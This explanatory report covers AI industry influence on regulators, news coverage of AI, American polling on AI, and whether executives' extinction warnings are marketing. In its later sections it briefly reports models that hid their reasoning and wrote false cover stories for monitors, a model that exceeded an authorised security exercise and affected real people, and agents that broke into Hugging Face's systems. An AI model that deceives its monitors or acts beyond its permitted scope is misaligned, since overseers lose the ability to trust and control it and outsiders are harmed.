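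The defence is strongest on factual questions, such as whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous ability. It is much weaker on whether the public should accept a risk, who should pay for the damage, or whether a school should use the product, because engineers have no special authority on those questions. Leach cites the media scholar Nathan Schneider, who warns that if people believe only experts in a technology can regulate it, the industry gains undue influence over the rules.

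Most proposed remedies would give officials sources of expertise outside the AI industry. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops methods for testing AI, and independent money for universities and think tanks. Congress had its own specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it founded in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. More expertise may not produce stricter laws, though. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that offices with technical staff are sometimes less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could be because the staff bring the industry's assumptions with them, or because some proposals are bad.

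Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough, and one expected a requirement to publish lobbyists' meetings with officials to help only slightly. Such a requirement would not cover the assumptions a senator can pick up at a public hearing. Limits on moving between government and industry would reduce conflicts of interest, but they would also keep out some of the people who understand the systems best. Many interviewees thought that nobody could do much about officials' deference to executives they admire.

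Birhane and colleagues put more weight on outside pressure. They want independent audits of AI systems, investigative journalism, lawsuits, and alliances with trade unions and climate groups. They also repeat the OECD's advice to consult a wide range of people and publish clear codes of conduct. Audits seem the most useful of these against narrative capture, because they can produce measurements that contradict a company's description of its product.

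The timing of consultation may matter as much as the number of people consulted. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the most important stage is when officials decide what the problem is, before anyone has drafted a law. Inviting unions, consumer groups and independent researchers at that point would cost little, and the Senate could have done it in May 2023, when two of its first three witnesses came from OpenAI and IBM. Wei and colleagues warn that wider consultation also takes time, and AI companies may release several new models in the meantime.

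## News coverage of AI and what the public believes

Few people watch Senate hearings. Most learn about AI from the news, advertisements and using it. In the United States, people who worry about AI far outnumber people who are excited about it. If the companies' account dominated what the public heard, most people would presumably be as hopeful as the companies are.

### Who the newspapers quote

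Journalists give the industry a lot of space. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles about AI from July 2021 to June 2022. Of these, 100 came from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Three graduate students labelled each article on 40 points, including whether it stressed AI's benefits or its costs, and agreed closely on a test set. They also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the product. Both company executives and university researchers developing the system counted as having a stake.

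| Who the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Those people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Four in five articles quoted at least one person with a stake. The large difference between 71 and 12 per cent doesn't show that the sources caused the tone, because an article's subject can determine both. A reporter covering a new product will call the people who made it, while a reporter investigating a biased hiring tool will call the applicants it rejected.

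Coverage also varied by newspaper. The Journal stressed benefits in 58 per cent of its articles and costs in 27 per cent, compared with 29 and 50 per cent for the Post. If the Journal's reporters also rely more on company sources, part of the difference in the table comes from the newspaper. The last row is also small, since 12 per cent of 41 is five articles, and it includes articles that quoted nobody.

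A better test would compare how several newspapers covered the same announcement, with and without outside sources. There is some evidence that reporters can resist their sources. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38 per cent in the Times still stressed costs, because the journalists added their own criticism, compared with only 7 per cent in the Journal.

An article can be mainly positive without being hype. Vicsek and colleagues looked for grand language, such as comparisons of AI with fire or electricity, and for complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises. Most articles contained neither, but disappointment was more common than hype. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two, often linked to someone with a stake in the product, while disappointment could fill a whole article, such as a July 2021 Times article on what had become of IBM's Watson.

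The optimism was mostly about the future. Articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI were almost four times as likely to describe a brighter future as articles that quoted only outsiders. But nine in ten articles were mainly about the present, and a little over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings.

An earlier British study also found that industry had a large role in AI coverage. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 report by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

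Both studies may be out of date. The American sample ends five months before ChatGPT came out, when the three papers were publishing less about AI than they had in 2019. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared in it. Reporters who complained about AI's failings were writing about much weaker systems than today's. Coverage rose sharply in 2023, and studies of its tone since then have had conflicting results. Vicsek and colleagues cite some that found more emphasis on risk than before and one that found that coverage was still mostly positive. Most of these studies examined only headlines or parts of articles.

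Their own count of articles ends in 2024, but surveys give a rough idea of how much people have heard since then. According to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the share of American adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 48 per cent in February 2026. These figures cover advertisements and conversations as well as news.

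### How the New York Times covered ChatGPT

Jascha Bareis studied the period just after the one Vicsek and colleagues chose. *Ask Me Anything* draws on the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis picked the articles by hand from 866 search results.

Bareis thinks four elements built up the hype. First, companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the early ones often got facts wrong. OpenAI's page invited users to "Ask me anything". Then people became alarmed by the chatbots' strange behaviour, especially after the Times reporter Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Next, the press described the companies' rivalry as a battle. Finally, the open letters of 2023 warned of catastrophe, which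 Bareis thinks drew attention away from questions about who controls the technology.

Bareis found that the Times used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Bareis also quotes Google's head, Sundar Pichai, telling the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. Pichai had a reason to sound responsible, but a newspaper also benefits from an exciting contest and can exaggerate without the industry's help.

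This kind of study can show how a story fits together, but not how common it was. Bareis interpreted the articles but did not count how many were alarmed, admiring or sober in tone. Selecting articles about what chatbots could do also made expressions of amazement more likely. Bareis asserts that such framing strongly influences non-specialists, but the study includes no evidence about readers.

### What Americans tell pollsters

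The Pew Research Center, which does not take positions on policy, has asked Americans since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the answers:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
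| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The second survey ran about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Almost all of the rise in concern came in the next eight months, and concern has hardly changed since, although AI has improved greatly.

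Young adults are an exception. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of adults under 30 were mainly concerned about AI in 2022, 42 per cent in 2023 and 55 per cent in 2026.

Survey results vary with the wording of the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls of people who signed themselves up, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a random sample, 3 per cent agreed.

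Pew's June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on 3,270 adults whom the firm surveyed in May for Bentley University, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. The three asked different questions:

| Pollster | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
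| Gallup | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm or more good in your day-to-day life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

The share of positive answers is almost four times as large in the poll without a middle answer. Many people who choose "equally" in the other surveys may therefore be mildly hopeful, though the questions differ in other ways too. Negative answers still outnumber positive ones in every survey Roser compared.

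Pollsters also disagree about the trend. The share of Gallup's respondents with a negative view of AI fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent, while Pew's equivalent figure barely changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern in a poll from mid-September, but later that month Quinnipiac found its own figures "little changed" since March. YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, while Quinnipiac asked how AI would affect people's daily lives. YouGov also draws its respondents from a panel that people choose to join.

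Quinnipiac found 73 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". The words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. Somebody who put the risk at one in a hundred might still be very concerned, so the result is weak evidence of how likely people think a disaster is.

### Trust and regulation

Few Americans trust companies with AI. In February 2026 Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Eight per cent had a great deal or quite a bit, and 59 per cent had little or none. In a Gallup poll about businesses' use of AI, 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some". In a Quinnipiac poll, only 3 per cent trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, and 45 per cent didn't trust them at all. Americans may still think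 these leaders are brilliant, but that has not made most people trust them.

Support for regulation is broad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed this. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

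Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, while 12 per cent want less. The poll found support for more regulation even among the heaviest users of AI. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but neutral pollsters have also found majorities for more regulation in both parties.

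People want the government to regulate AI but don't trust it to do so well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Some of this distrust is party loyalty. From 2024 to 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, this lack of confidence rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. In Navigator's poll, Americans most trusted independent experts outside the government and the industry to regulate AI.

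Most of these findings are about one country. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broad support for regulation in seven countries, but general attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, reproduced in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83 per cent of respondents in China said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

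### The public and AI experts

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2024 Pew asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found most of the experts through the author and speaker lists of AI conferences.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
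| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts know more about AI than most people, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it, so knowledge can't be the only reason their views differ from the public's. Ignorance can't explain the public's distrust of the companies either, because the experts distrusted them almost as much.

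The two groups may not differ in the same way on catastrophic risks. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison of US voters and AI experts in which both favoured regulation, but the voters rated society-wide risks as more likely and more severe. But experts don't dismiss these risks. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

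### Experiments on readers

Researchers can test whether news coverage changes people's minds by randomly assigning participants different texts to read. Polls can't show this, because people choose what they read. Few researchers have run such experiments on accounts of AI. In 2025, Hoes and Gilardi wrote in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that there was "insufficient knowledge" about the effect of such accounts.

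Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested a common complaint, which Bareis also makes, that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from the harm it does now. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Three groups each read five of these, one group about extinction or similar catastrophes, another about present harms such as bias, and the third about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing.

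The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These changes are modest, about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

The experiments found no consistent sign that catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. In the third, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People in all the groups thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

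This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, which is about what individual readers worry about, but the complaint can also be about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects what governments discuss, which research gets money and which experts people consult. Institutions may have to choose between topics even when readers don't, because a senator can hold only a limited number of hearings.

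Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a different complaint, that describing AI in human terms misleads people. Between January and May 2026 they gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles to read, either about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half the participants read versions that used human terms, saying for example that nobody knows how models "think", while the other half read that nobody knows the "mechanisms" behind them. The researchers questioned participants before and after reading, and dropped anyone who failed a comprehension test.

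The human-like wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 attitudes, including whom to blame for an AI system's mistakes and whether AI would replace doctors. When they combined the two kinds of system, the results favoured no effect on 12 attitudes and were inconclusive on the other. They cite two earlier studies with similar findings. These results weaken the argument that words like "hallucination" mislead people by themselves, though one reading session can't reproduce years of exposure.

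A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about AI's catastrophic dangers. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the results fit a change than no change, was about 147,000 for the first attitude and 37 for the second. Anything over 10 counts as strong evidence. However, a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large a change is, and the researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers. The results were inconclusive on whether readers' views about losing control of AI had changed, even though such articles usually warn about that.

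A live event can change people's estimates of AI risk more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and a fifth lowered it. But the attendees had chosen to come, most were already worried, and there was no control group.

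These studies all measured opinions soon after people had read or listened to something, so they can't show how long the changes last. They also provide more evidence about warnings than about promotion. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about AI's benefits, but their article concentrates on the effect of the warnings. None of the studies varied how a text described the companies or their founders, so they can't show whether calling a founder a genius makes readers more willing to believe the founder's forecasts.

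### Why people worry despite the promotion

There is only weak survey evidence that people worry about AI because they have used it and disliked it. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults and are more negative about its effects, but among chatbot users of all ages, 61 per cent told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots helped their productivity and 9 per cent said they hurt it. People are also more pessimistic about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to their own lives. Forty per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent expected it to be good, compared with 31 and 23 per cent for their own lives. If the worry came mainly from bad experiences with AI, people would probably be at least as pessimistic about their own lives as about society.

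Experience could also matter less directly, for example through trouble finding a first job. According to Pew, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent between 2024 and 2026. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that people's concerns varied with whether they had used a model such as ChatGPT, as well as with trust in science, gender and support for caution about new technology. A survey like this can't show whether using AI changes people's minds or whether hopeful people are quicker to try it.

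Distrust of the companies better explains why promotion doesn't reassure people, since readers who distrust a company will discount its promises. Distrust and worry have also risen together among adults under 30. In Gallup's surveys, the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent. But worry about AI could just as easily cause the distrust.

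Studies conflict on whether distrust predicts support for regulating AI. In the seven-country study, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to favour regulation, but trust in technology firms made no significant difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses American survey data, found that trust did predict support for slowing AI down, though the direction of the effect depended on whether people trusted the government or the industry. The two studies covered different policies, which may account for some of the disagreement.

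The companies' own warnings are a third possible explanation. Concern jumped in the months when technology leaders signed the pause letter and the statement on extinction, but the arrival of ChatGPT could explain the jump just as well, and surveys taken months apart can't separate the two. People's stated fears fit this explanation less well. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between.

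Warnings about job losses are more likely than warnings about extinction to have shaped public opinion. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, which is close to what Dario Amodei and other executives have predicted. But Pew reports that job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021, before the executives' recent forecasts. Around that time, only five of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied mentioned mass job losses. People may have remembered coverage from the 2010s, when predictions of mass unemployment were common, or they may have drawn their own conclusions about what employers would do.

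People can also fear for their jobs without being impressed by AI. In 2026, Gallup's respondents still rated AI worse than people at every task the firm had also asked about in 2023, including driving and giving medical advice. That fits Blix and Glimmer's argument that even mediocre software can threaten workers.

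## Are warnings about AI a form of advertising?

The leaders of several AI companies have said for years that AI could kill many people. Companies seldom say such things about their own products, and some critics think the warnings help to sell AI. They call this criti-hype, meaning criticism or warning that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product's power and so spreads them.

### How the charge returned in 2026

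Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining more about critics than about companies, because a professor who believes a start-up's boasts and warns of terrible results gives the start-up free advertising. A podcast from Vice applied the idea to social media and genetics as well as AI.

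Yann LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, praised the essay and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Meta was building AI models and had good reason to want people to believe the dangers were imaginary. So companies can also gain when critics are accused of criti-hype.

In September 2026 critics applied the word "hype" to the AI companies' own staff. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, backed him. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said the company still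 had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Jan Leike had written a very similar post when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 6 million people saw it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) partly attributes the difference to anger about data centres, which had turned many Americans against the industry by then. It also cites research on "availability cascades", in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether he was right.

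The British writer Richard Seymour replied within days, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), Merchant thought the story left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He recalled that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later admitted he had invented it while trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956.

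In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect that October, Ball connected the warnings to the other stories that favour the companies. In his account, the industry has taught the public that exceptional men build machines nobody else can understand, and that nobody can stop them, so the danger becomes further proof of their genius. He was dismayed that interviewers asked so little about where the estimates came from.

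These writers were adding to a longer case that James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, had made in Noema in December 2025. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, called the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". Put together, the argument usually runs like this:

1. AI companies warn that their products could be catastrophic.
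2. The warnings make the products look powerful.
3. The companies gain when their products look powerful.
4. So the warnings are marketing, and the public may disregard them.

The last line combines three claims: that the speakers don't believe what they say, that the warnings help the companies, and that the danger isn't real. People can accept one without the others. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the Coxon affair "an op" and still told its readers to take the concerns seriously.

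### Whether the speakers believe it

People feared losing control of AI long before today's AI companies existed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people couldn't interrupt a machine once it had started, they had better be sure they had given it the right purpose. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. None of the three men was selling an AI system. The AI researcher David Krueger made this point in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published on openparliament.ca, and called the claim that the warnings are a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false".

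Altman also feared AI before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, ten months before it opened, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Seymour accepts that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI.

O'Sullivan uses the same history to argue against the warnings. He describes Good's idea, and John von Neumann's earlier remarks about a technological "singularity", as speculation that people repeated until it sounded like prophecy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then made it respectable in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and wealthy donors paid for research on it. This is a fair account of how an untested idea can gain authority, but it isn't evidence that anybody was pretending.

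People have also given up jobs over the danger. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI. Leike left OpenAI complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. Daniel Kokotajlo probably risked the most. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, and expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

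Those who stayed seem to believe the warnings too. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer think the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, according to more than two dozen people who knew about the two companies' internal debates. In internal tests, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

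Her sources also said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Employees would be unlikely to tell a reporter this as part of an advertising campaign. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

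The sincerity of researchers doesn't show what their executives believe. Anthropic was also founded partly out of fear of AI and attracts people who share that fear, so fifty worried employees there are not fifty independent opinions. Krueger suspects that chief executives sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thinks they are mostly scared of what they are building and would like somebody to step in. There is little evidence that the warnings are a pretence, and Seymour, one of the best-known critics, doesn't claim that they are. He writes that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger.

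### What the companies gain

The claim that warnings help the companies is more plausible. An investor who believes a company may build something that could end the world will easily believe it may build something worth trillions. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, a New Republic column of May 2026, complained that companies like Anthropic warn of danger and "then rake in tens of billions of dollars".

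The share sale made this suspicion much stronger. When Hubinger backed Coxon, Anthropic was weeks away from a public offering that might value it at up to $2 trillion. Axios reported that people widely took his post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November. The price rose 17 per cent on the first day, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion.

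The timing is weak evidence, because AI companies raise money almost continuously, so nearly any warning will come shortly before a share sale. The warnings also continued after the shares began trading. Mills published her report five days later, and Terrats (2026) writes in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. They had recovered by early December. One volatile week can't show that fear lowers share prices, much less that it raises them.

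Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick paper saying that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He means to show how absurd the companies sound, but the example also shows why such warnings would be risky as advertising, since Ford's paper would put people off buying the truck.

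Danger can attract buyers only if it comes from the quality they are paying for. A model that can break into a well-defended network is frightening but also impressive, and a customer may want that skill for defence. A model that deceives its users or ignores their instructions is a bad product for a bank. Coxon and Hubinger were warning that nobody knows how to keep future models under control, which is closer to Newport's example of the burning truck.

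Some warnings read like good news for investors. On 10 November, in the filing it had to make before selling shares, Anthropic said it had met its own safety threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what current ones had done. A fund manager might see a growth forecast in a statement that a safety researcher would see as a danger signal. Because the law requires companies to tell buyers about serious risks, the statement is poor evidence of either honesty or salesmanship.

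Companies might also gain from laws prompted by their warnings. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that their companies draft and that hinder smaller or foreign rivals. O'Sullivan thinks authority is the larger benefit. He argues that by presenting themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", executives win huge investment, light regulation and the right to decide for everyone else.

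The part about light regulation doesn't fit his own evidence very well. He points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, who had to share safety information with the government. This burdened the same companies that were giving the warnings, at least until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The view that warnings about AI are advertising fits poorly with the reaction in autumn 2026, which a company seeking gentle rules that it could write itself is unlikely to have planned. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI "kill switch". The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had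 already announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the country had strict safety rules. In The Nation, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

So the warnings probably help with some investors, and they plainly cost the companies something in Washington. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

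### Whether the danger is real

The danger from AI could be real even if every warning about it earned a company money, just as Edison's lamp could work even if he stood to gain from a fall in gas shares. Outsiders have to test the systems to find out how dangerous they are. The best-placed testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, which is independent of the companies but relies on them for access.

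AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. No model had beaten the institute's much easier test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network, until April. AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real attack on a well-run company would be harder. But AISI, which has no shares to sell, found the kind of ability that the companies had been warning about.

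It also found models doing things nobody had asked for. In one security exercise, AISI told Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left the model with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

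Neither result means that a catastrophe is close. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its present models were unlikely to cause serious harm. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk.

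That review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more of the company's private data for a second review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

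These reviews are hard to reconcile with the advertising theory. A company trying to attract investors by frightening them would overstate the danger of its products, but outsiders who have checked Anthropic's formal safety documents have found them too reassuring.

Tests of today's models cannot confirm estimates of the chance of extinction, however, because those estimates concern future systems. Hinton says 10 to 20 per cent, Musk has gone as high as 20, and Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25. Nobody calculated these figures from data. Axios suggests that people in AI laboratories can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger who heard it from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and describe the idea that AI could escape human control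 as "highly contested".

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, makes the fair complaint that journalists repeat such round numbers without asking for evidence. He also wrote, on 8 October, that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. People still run the research, so this isn't what Hubinger fears, but it looks like an early part of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

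Seymour makes the more basic objection that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He thinks researchers who say that a model "wants" to avoid being switched off are describing a regular pattern in its output and then wrongly treating that description as the cause. He may be right about what goes on inside a model, but this matters less for safety, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems whether or not they wanted anything. To answer the safety concern, Seymour would need to show that such patterns will stay weak or easy to correct as models improve.

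Leigh Phillips answered the sceptics in the same magazine, Jacobin, the next day with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He agrees that Silicon Valley has a record of expensive nonsense, including the Metaverse, and that many predicted apocalypses never came. But he points out that the wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf is real, and that the story's lesson is that false alarms make people slow to respond to a true one.

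Some people are arguing about the danger of AI on its merits. The psychologist Steven Pinker has set out reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, and in October the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker answered at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguished ordinary AI safety from predictions of doom. The exchange has been bad-tempered, and Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", but a reader can follow it without first deciding what Anthropic's motives are.

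### What the critics have right

The critics' best argument holds even if nobody is lying. Seymour argues that people who think AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone use that risk to justify continuing to build it, on the grounds that if careful people don't, worse ones will. O'Sullivan adds that safety teams give a company moral cover. An executive whose staff publish papers on preventing human extinction can make an ordinary rule about, say, workplace monitoring look trivial. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, argues that sincere believers still do harm because they run reckless experiments in pursuit of it instead of making useful products.

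This argument shows that a company can profit from a belief it honestly holds. That is a good reason not to give the company special authority, but not a reason to ignore the danger. People can take the danger seriously without trusting the company. Sanders and Casar, for example, accept the warning and conclude that nobody, including Anthropic, should build superintelligence.

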